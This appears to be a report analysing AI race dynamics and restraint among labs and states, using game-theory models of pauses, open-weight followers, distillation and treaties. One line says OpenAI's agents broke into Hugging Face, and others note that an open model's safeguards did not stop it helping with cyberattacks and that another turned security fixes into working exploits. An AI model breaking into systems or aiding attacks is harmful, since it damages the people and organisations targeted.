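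There is little sign that Google's caution depended on what rivals did, though it looked like tacit restraint. The reasons its leaders gave concerned Google's own reputation and business, and would have applied even if no other laboratory had existed. Google had a very profitable search engine and little to gain by releasing a chatbot first, so holding back was its static best reply as long as nobody else released one. Lemoine predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google would release LaMDA if a rival's product became a real threat, and he was broadly right. But the prospect of a response deters a rival only if the rival expects it and cares about it, and OpenAI seems to have expected so little of ChatGPT that it had no reason to think about Google's response.

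Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022, when it finished training the first version of Claude. According to Perrigo, Amodei decided against releasing it to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo in 2024, and in February 2026 he called it "very commercially expensive", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The smallest and poorest laboratory at the frontier had given up a large immediate gain for the sake of later years, which no short-run player would do.

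Anthropic's decision to wait had no effect on OpenAI, which did not know about it. OpenAI's executives reportedly hurried ChatGPT out because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If they had known Anthropic was waiting on purpose, they might have felt less pressure, but they might equally have seen a chance to get ahead.

There is little evidence that frontier AI developers shared a restraint in 2022, but if anyone broke one, it was OpenAI. OpenAI was also not an obvious short-run player. It was seven years old, had a billion dollars from Microsoft, and in 2019 had at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

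Google's caution also led De Freitas and Shazeer to leave in 2021 and found Character, whose chatbots reached the public in 2022. They were frustrated that they could not release their work at Google, and Shazeer said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". An incumbent that holds back can lose the people who know how to go faster. Google rehired both founders in August 2024, less than three years after they started Character, in a deal reportedly worth 2.7 billion dollars that also gave it a licence to Character's technology.

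How much ChatGPT changed is open to dispute, and the people best placed to know have an interest in the answer. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. In Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, the Google co-founder says that the company underinvested and was "too scared to bring it to people". Either way, Google did not go back to its old habits. By the time it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, its search team had simplified its reviews and accepted more unpredictable answers, according to Big Technology.

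### xAI and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. He had registered a company named X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

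Musk broke no existing restraint by founding xAI around the time he signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, although the timing looks bad. The letter was an explicit request, and none of the leading developers agreed to it. The closest any came was in April, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In xAI's own published tests, the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. On that evidence, xAI kept to the letter's terms even as Musk was building it to compete with the laboratories the letter addressed.

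Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. If he meant this, he was a conditional cooperator who expected everyone else to race. A patient developer with that expectation also races, so an observer cannot tell it apart from one that ignores the future. A less generous explanation for his support is that a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would not have slowed a company that had no model yet, and would have given it six months to catch up. Any newcomer can call for restraint on those terms, so Musk's signature on the pause letter is poor evidence of what xAI would have done if the leaders had stopped.

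xAI's pace was not driven by a shortage of cash, because Musk's fortune and reputation with investors kept the company funded. In 2024 it installed about 100,000 Nvidia processors in Memphis in 122 days, and it soon doubled that number. Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July, were among the strongest models of their time on several benchmarks, less than two and a half years after xAI was registered.

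SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. That September, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay as head of what is now SpaceXAI. A newcomer that catches up then has something to lose, and may come to value restraint for that reason. The events of 2023 are a reason to see how SpaceXAI acts before believing that Musk now values restraint.

### The price of reaching the frontier

Few startups could repeat what xAI did. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between 30 and 300 million dollars to train, that frontier models of that year would cost on the order of 1 billion, and that the trend pointed to about 10 billion for the next generation. A newcomer also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and a data centre. xAI raised 6 billion dollars in May 2024, another 6 billion that December and 20 billion in January 2026. In mid-2025 the press reported that it was spending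 about 1 billion dollars a month. At that rate, the 2026 round would last about twenty months.

These are the best-known laboratories founded since 2023, with the money they had reportedly raised:

| Laboratory | Founded | Reported funding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | about 40 billion dollars by January 2026, partly debt | at the frontier in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | paid for by its founder's hedge fund | close to the frontier from January 2025 |
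| Mistral | 2023 | about 2.8 billion euros by September 2025 | behind the leaders |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | 3 billion dollars by April 2025 | no product by late 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | 2 billion dollars by July 2025 | a tool for adapting other developers' models, October 2025 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said the final training run for its V3 model cost under 6 million dollars. That figure excludes earlier research and the purchase of processors, but it suggests that following the leaders is much cheaper than leading, especially when the leaders publish their models. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears, as other smaller developers do, that a slowdown would keep the current leaders ahead.

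The cost of developing frontier models has mixed effects on restraint. It keeps out startups without a rich backer, which are the most likely to behave like short-run players. A backer such as a cloud company or a hedge fund will usually still be there when the race resumes. But the cost also forces frontier startups to seek new money every year or two, and their survival then depends on their latest model, as in the example with chances of 70% and 85%.

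Safe Superintelligence tried to escape this pressure by promising investors no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, and they said their business model would protect their work from short-term commercial pressures. Investors put in $1 billion that September and another $2 billion the next spring. Gross left for Meta in summer 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company. That November, Sutskever said he might release something earlier than planned, partly because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI.

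A startup with that much money and no customers can look about as far ahead as any startup can, but that does not make it a party to any restraint. It has no product on sale, so rivals have almost nothing from which to judge its pace and could not tell if it had sped up. The founders' announcement also said that they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible", provided that safety stayed ahead.

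## Open-weight models and how fast they follow the leaders

When a startup that sells access to its model closes, the model usually goes offline, but an open-weight model stays in circulation because other people have copies of its weights (trained parameters). DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and most other leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. These developers follow the frontier closely, and the incumbents have few ways to punish them. How much they endanger restraint depends on how much of their progress comes from following the leaders rather than from their own work.

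### Why an open release is hard to punish

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it, block some of them, or withdraw the model. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. An open release therefore can't be reversed, whereas the citric acid cartel could reverse a member's overproduction.

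Other developers can also continue a publisher's work, so driving one publisher out of business would not stop it. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model with a technical report and three of its training tools, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation of how Chinese labs keep up: DeepSeek publishes a strong base model, and the others do the later stages of training themselves.

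The publisher may also have little to lose to rivals, whereas incumbent A stands to lose its 3 a period. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and says it is very hard to make money from models that anyone can get for free. The smaller Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, resemble the startup whose survival depended on its next model. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that they are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise funds.

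Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still released the model openly. A company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less by letting others host its model.

These publishers can still be influenced to some degree. Moonshot has paying subscribers, and it evidently values recognition, since the licence of an earlier model, K2, required very large commercial users to display the model's name. All of the publishers need chips, which governments can try to withhold. Their own government may also limit them. A guest on the Sinica Podcast discussed reports that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on sending model weights abroad.

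The incumbents have not treated open release as something to punish. In July 2026, 25 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Several signatories publish open models themselves.

### GPT-2 and Kimi K3

GPT-2 is an early example of a leader holding back a model and a newcomer releasing a copy. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-parameter model but published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It planned to release larger versions in stages while watching for misuse.

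In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He argued that developers needed to form a habit of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published their own copy of GPT-2, trained with about 50,000 dollars' worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that others could easily do the same, so withholding it would protect nobody. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

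Leahy held back even though he had nothing to fear from OpenAI, which the theory of short-run players would not predict. His decision kept a copy of GPT-2 off the internet for a few weeks. This kind of restraint works only if everyone who can afford to make a copy holds back, and in 2019 a great many people could afford the 50,000 dollars it took.

Kimi K3 was a far larger undertaking. Moonshot unveiled it on 16 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), counted down to the release of the weights on 27 July, so Moonshot had announced an irreversible step eleven days ahead. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so few people can run the model at home, but any company with enough servers can. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models for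 cyber risk reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

In May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasts this estimate with K3, which ten weeks later rivalled the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks did not measure cyber capabilities, however, which weakens the contrast. The Decoder reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though ahead of every other open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

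### Breaking the restraint or spreading what the leaders have

A newcomer breaks restraint at the frontier if it builds a model more capable than those of the leaders who are holding back. K3 did not surpass the leaders, but it gave many more people capabilities close to those the leaders already had. A slowdown can still work despite releases like K3 if its aim is to keep anyone from building a dangerously capable model, but not if its aim is to keep existing capabilities out of the wrong hands.

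The spread of capability also creates risks. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's work on the subject, describes a test from October 2026 in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly 1,000 dollars each, before users had received the fixes. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous version, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

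Open models also take the incumbents' customers. In the week K3 appeared, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios. Most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and the price difference is large. AISI paid about $85 for a long hacking test on Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated the cost of the same test on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did worse, at $1.19. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

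By the formula for a newcomer that always pushes, these losses weaken restraint only if they are larger for an incumbent that holds back (x) than for one that races (y). A customer who switches because an open model is good enough at a fiftieth of the price would leave whether the incumbent held back or raced. A customer who would pay for a model a year ahead of the open ones, but not for one three months ahead, would leave only if the leaders let their lead shrink.

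### How long the lag is

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, it measured the time back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the closed labs do not release everything they have.

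AISI compared models only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has few such networks. It also warns that neither comparison predicts whether open models will match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks when it was released, but well below the best closed American models.

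The measured lag also depends on how one counts the months. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. That method measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. The best closed model then available scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2.

An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the true lag is perhaps two months longer because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models. The comparison between Chinese and American models overlaps heavily with the one between open and closed models.

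| Estimate | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open and closed, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | open and closed, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | open and closed, hacking | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | open and closed, hacking | models of April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
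| Epoch AI | open and closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American, by public release | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is growing slightly on Epoch's general index but shrinking on AISI's tests, and neither covers the autumn's new chip rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to reach as much as nine months. Over a longer period, it has shortened. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first open model to match GPT-4 to more than a year after GPT-4's release, whereas DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, though without fully matching it.

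### What the followers get from the leaders

Fast following means progressing faster by copying or learning from the leaders. Its best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American labs now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to reach a goal by trial and error. A follower can train on the results without repeating the trials. In one study, a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples written by a larger one. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

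The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation has spread into ordinary industrial use but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. Not all Chinese labs rely on it. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading ones, complains that people blame a whole country for what a few labs are accused of.

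ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riding close behind the leader reduces wind resistance. A lab that trails by a few months can copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data for a fraction of what the leaders paid when it was new. It may also benefit from spies, published research and gossip.

How much all this adds is uncertain. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past experience should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more, and concludes that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments.

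### A simple model of the gap

A large share of borrowed progress changes what happens when the leaders slow down, because there is then less to borrow. The model below is an illustration and does not come from the published work. Let G be the gap between leaders and followers, measured in months of progress at the leaders' usual speed. The leaders move at speed v, the followers could manage speed o on their own, and κ is the strength of fast following. The gap changes each month by

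v − o − κG

The last term means that followers gain more the further behind they are, because there is more to copy. If v = 1, o = 0.5 and κ = 1/12 per month, the gap settles at 6 months, where G/12 equals 0.5. The followers then advance as fast as the leaders, with half of their speed coming from copying them.

If the leaders stop completely, the followers' speed falls from 1 to 0.5 as they run out of things to copy, and the gap closes in 12 × ln 2 months, or about 8.3. If the leaders go at half speed, the gap shrinks to 2.2 months after a year and 0.8 after two, but never closes. Leaders keep their lead as long as they go at least as fast as the followers could unaided. Hindustan Times makes the same point with a water-skier, who cannot overtake the boat that tows him, though the comparison fails if the boat goes slower than he could swim.

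A gap of 6 months is compatible with very different values of o and κ, and they matter a great deal:

| Followers' own speed (o) | Following (κ) | Leaders stop | Leaders go at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/8 | lead gone after 11 months | lead settles at 2 months |
| 0.5 | 1/12 | lead gone after 8 months | lead shrinks towards zero |
| 0.75 | 1/24 | lead gone after 7 months | lead gone after 17 months |
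| 1 | 0 | lead gone after 6 months | lead gone after 12 months |

A full stop loses the lead within a year in every row of the table. The case for moderate restraint, by contrast, depends almost entirely on how much of the followers' progress comes from their own work, which the measured lag does not show. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this objection in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* and ask what the gap would be during a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found nobody in Washington with a clear answer to the separate question of how large a lead it would insist on keeping.

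In the model, open models trail by 2.2 months of normal progress after a year of restraint, a gap that leaders at half speed take 4.4 months to cover. The delay before an open equivalent of a new closed model arrives would therefore fall from 6 months to 4.4, so defenders would lose less time than the shrinking gap suggests.

Fast following also weakens a threat to resume the race. Followers speed up when the leaders do, so a follower that mainly wants better models has no reason to fear a renewed race. A follower that competes with the leaders for customers still has some reason to, because the gap would widen again.

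The same shrinking gap could undermine the incumbents' restraint. Suppose that each month of lost lead lowers an incumbent's payoff in the running game by 0.2 per period. At half speed, in the second row of the table, the lead eventually shrinks by 6 months, so x exceeds y by 1.2 and the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In the first row, the lead shrinks by 4 months and the incumbents need only 0.7. Restraint is easier to sustain when followers depend heavily on the leaders.

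### Limited inputs and delayed releases

According to a ChinaTalk article, the United States would probably lose a sizable part of its lead, but not all of it, if its labs slowed down by accepting limits on inputs or methods, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. The article's reason is that each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. If a 16-fold computing advantage gives American labs a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If the labs gave up half of their computing power, their lead would shrink to 9.75 months, or about 5 if distillation still erased half of it. Giving up three-quarters would leave them a little over 3 months ahead after the same loss to distillation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks American labs have room to slow down,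 for a similar reason, but puts their advantage at nine to one. On the same scale that is a lead of about 10 months, so the labs could give up less.

IFP's method doesn't fit the gap model well, though. In its calculation, a lab with a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power stays 13 months behind as long as both sides add computing power at the same rate, whereas an unaided follower in the model falls further back every month when o is 0.5. Under IFP's method, followers match the leaders' normal speed by themselves, so leaders that slowed to half speed would lose their lead in between 13 months, if following continued at full strength, and 26 months, if the followers had to close the whole gap by themselves. A single cut in computing power is therefore much safer for the leaders than a permanently slower pace.

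In ChinaTalk's other scenario, labs keep building at full speed but hold each model back longer for safety tests. If following the leaders saves followers six months and the labs hold their models for six more months, the followers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. According to the article, the true gap might even widen.

The model can represent this by letting followers copy only what the leaders have released. If the leaders release nothing for six months and then stay six months ahead of their own public models, their internal lead grows from 6 months to 7.3 by the end of the wait and keeps growing towards 12. Their public lead falls to 1.3 months by the end of the wait and takes about ten more months to return to 4. The growth in the internal lead is probably exaggerated. If half of what followers learn comes through channels that a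 delay doesn't close, such as espionage and staff who change jobs, the internal lead settles at 9 months.

Release delays keep capabilities from spreading but do not slow the race inside the labs, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. They also reduce the leaders' revenue, since customers can buy only what is public. ChinaTalk expects the labs to lose revenue, though it doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. An incumbent with a public lead of little more than a month would be strongly tempted to release early.

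The followers' speed could change. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation, because distilling may help a company close the gap but will hardly get it past the leaders. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can afford this because it has other income, and it is behaving like a long-run player, accepting weaker models now for independence later. If other Chinese developers did the same, their models might look less impressive for a few years even as the leaders' room to slow down shrank.

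## Governments that join the race late

Few heads of government can plan as far ahead as ByteDance's founder. States outlive almost every company, but a government's priorities may last only until the next election. A leader may not care what happens after leaving office, and a successor may drop whatever the leader agreed to.

### States stay, leaders leave

In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In 2018, also under a new president, the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

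Priorities can also shift towards caution. Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in the summer of 2026, admitted that he first needed persuading to put a dedicated AI minister in his cabinet. Four months into the job, he could hardly believe how important the issue had become, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. He now wants a safety pact at the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. He would need both the United States and China to agree.

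The running game shows how much such changes matter. Suppose that A and B are states, and that each year there is a chance r that a change of government ends the restraint. This has the same effect as the chance of entry, so the condition becomes

δ(1 − r) ≥ 1/2

If one of the two governments has a 1/4 chance of changing each year, and half of all new governments would abandon the restraint, then r is 1/8 and a δ of 0.9 falls to about 0.79. If both governments are equally changeable, it falls to about 0.69. Restraint still holds in that case, but the highest yearly chance of entry at which it holds drops from 0.44 to about 0.27. For a leader who cares only about their own time in office and has a 1/4 chance of leaving each year, δ is 0.675 and the highest tolerable chance of entry is about 0.26.

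Elections threaten restraint more than these averages suggest, because the risk comes all at once. Suppose a government holds an election every four years, and each election ends the restraint with probability p. At δ = 0.9, restraint holds only if p is at most about 0.73. If the risk were spread evenly over the four years, the incumbents could tolerate a total probability of about 0.90 over the term. At δ = 0.6, the limits are about 0.30 for elections and 0.52 for evenly spread risk. Restraint is most fragile in the year before the vote, when each side has the least to lose by pushing ahead.

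Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the US Constitution bars him from another. Xi Jinping has had no term limit since 2018, and the rulers of the United Arab Emirates inherit their positions. Judged by how long their leaders can stay in power, the autocracies look more patient, although Xi is 73 and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows who would succeed him or what that person would want.

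### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects that nobody was slowing would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible first. Under his rule, the United States could use its lead as time to work on safety. How long that lead would last depends on how fast Chinese developers could go without American companies to follow.

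Qian doubts that any lead will ever feel large enough for the leader to slow down. In her account, people who cite China as a reason not to slow down mix the gap between models, which is measurable, with Chinese strengths in engineers, electricity and data, which matter little at the frontier. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chips are a scarcer input than electricity. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and companies on both sides train largely on the same internet. Qian concludes that the obstacle to slowing down is anxiety more than capability.

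Her evidence is good against the claim that China is about to overtake, but weaker against an official who wants a margin for what benchmarks miss, since a slowdown of several years would give China time to remedy its shortage of chips. Such an official should be able to say how large that margin is. If any Chinese strength can justify more speed, the incumbent's estimate of what it loses by restraining (x in the running game) has no upper limit, and no measured lead will make restraint worthwhile.

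TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Trump opposed giving up any of the US lead for a slowdown, arguing that it would let China catch up quickly. In November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.

In China, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) questioned the motives behind the proposal, noting that Amodei published his essay a day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares. It also listed Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power, including one worth $45 billion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term advantage into lasting barriers. David Sacks,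 a former White House official, made much the same accusation in the United States.

The danger can be real despite a commercial motive, and a company can buy computing power to serve customers while training new models more slowly. The more serious problem for China is that Amodei asked it to limit its pace while the United States kept its chip controls and its lead. A state that accepts those terms gives up its chance of catching up, so its payoff from mutual restraint may be well below the 3 that each incumbent gets in this report's example game.

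### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A formal dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to use it to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

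Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned only keeping the technology under human control, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a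 discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

None of this limits the pace of development. Bessent insisted that competition would continue, and the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A channel for reporting incidents would reveal accidents, but tacit restraint depends on noticing a rival that has sped up without having an accident. Exchanging test methods could help more if it gives each side a common measure of how capable the other's models are. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge could also make a close race more dangerous.

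### Smaller states with their own models

China is already close to the frontier, so it is an incumbent in most respects. Several smaller states also want their own models. Of these, the United Arab Emirates has tried longest. Its Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B, then the largest open language model, in September 2023, but later versions fell well behind the leaders. In September 2025, the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, which it adapted from a model by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Later K2 models are built on a base model that the institute trained itself.

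David Bellamy claims that the institute, his employer, is six months behind the frontier, which would put it level with the best Chinese developers. The government tests of open models covered Chinese ones, so his claim needs independent support. The first K2 Think suggests that a small state can look close to the frontier by starting from what someone else has published.

South Korea set a more explicit target. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models and gave them computing power, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used parts of a Chinese model. LG's team stayed in, and LG said its model ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models that month. The best closed models scored far higher on the same index.

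These projects are still too far behind, or too reliant on borrowed models, to threaten restraint among the leaders. The Emirates also have a lot to lose. They are building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for five gigawatts, with OpenAI as a customer and American chips that need export licences. A hereditary government with an investment that large is closer to a long-run player than most startups are. A long slowdown could make these projects a threat, because each year of it makes the frontier cheaper to reach.

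### Why outsiders gain from a treaty

If the leading states turned their restraint into a treaty, other governments would have to decide whether to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, examines how many countries would join a treaty to cut pollution. No world government can compel countries to make cuts, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members choose their cuts for the good of all members, while an outsider considers only itself but still benefits from the cleaner air that the members' cuts produce.

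A simple version has N identical countries. Each receives a benefit equal to the total cuts by everyone, and pays q²/2 for its own cut q. A country on its own cuts by 1, because that is where its own benefit and cost balance. Each of k members cuts by k, since it counts the benefit to all k of them. With ten countries:

| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 9.5 |
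| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A fourth country would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members no matter how many countries there are. It captures about two-thirds of the possible gain with four countries and about 12% with ten. Barrett found that larger treaties can last under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mostly when cooperation adds little.

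If slowing down reduces a risk of disaster that threatens everyone, it resembles cutting pollution. By that comparison, a treaty would hold if only the United States and China could reach the frontier, but problems would begin once a fourth state could. The comparison is also too optimistic for AI, because a country outside a pollution treaty gains only cleaner air, while a country outside an AI treaty could also overtake the members.

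### When fear of disaster is enough

States might also hold back without any treaty or threat, simply because racing frightens them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Theirs is the two-player model that includes the Trust case. Each of two states either races, which leaves a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which leaves none. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both states C. If the rival pauses, a state pauses too when

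C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and B measures how much racing improves its chances. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building a superintelligence would take.

In the harshest case that Roussel and colleagues plot, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Two equal states can then sustain a mutual pause if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good (C ≥ 1.6). But mutual racing is also an equilibrium until C reaches about 8.9, so between those two values a pause requires each state to trust the other. If W is 0.7, the minimum C for a pause falls to 0.8.

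A state that is behind needs a higher C before it will pause. If it has only a 10% chance of winning when both states pause, racing raises that to 33%, and it pauses only if C is at least 3.7. The leader, with its 90% chance, pauses whatever the laggard does once C reaches about 1. Between these two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. This fairly describes a government that joins the race late while the incumbents hold back.

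Roussel and colleagues model only two players and expect that more would make a moratorium harder. Their formula can be extended to more states, though they do not do this. If the additional states compete by the same rule, the condition for joining a mutual pause keeps its form and depends, for each state, only on that state's own P. Equal states need a C (how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is) of about 2.4 when there are three of them and 3.1 when there are five. The threshold never rises above about 4.2, however many newcomers arrive and however far behind they are. If every government believed that losing control was more than about 4.2 times as bad as winning was good, none would want to break a general pause.

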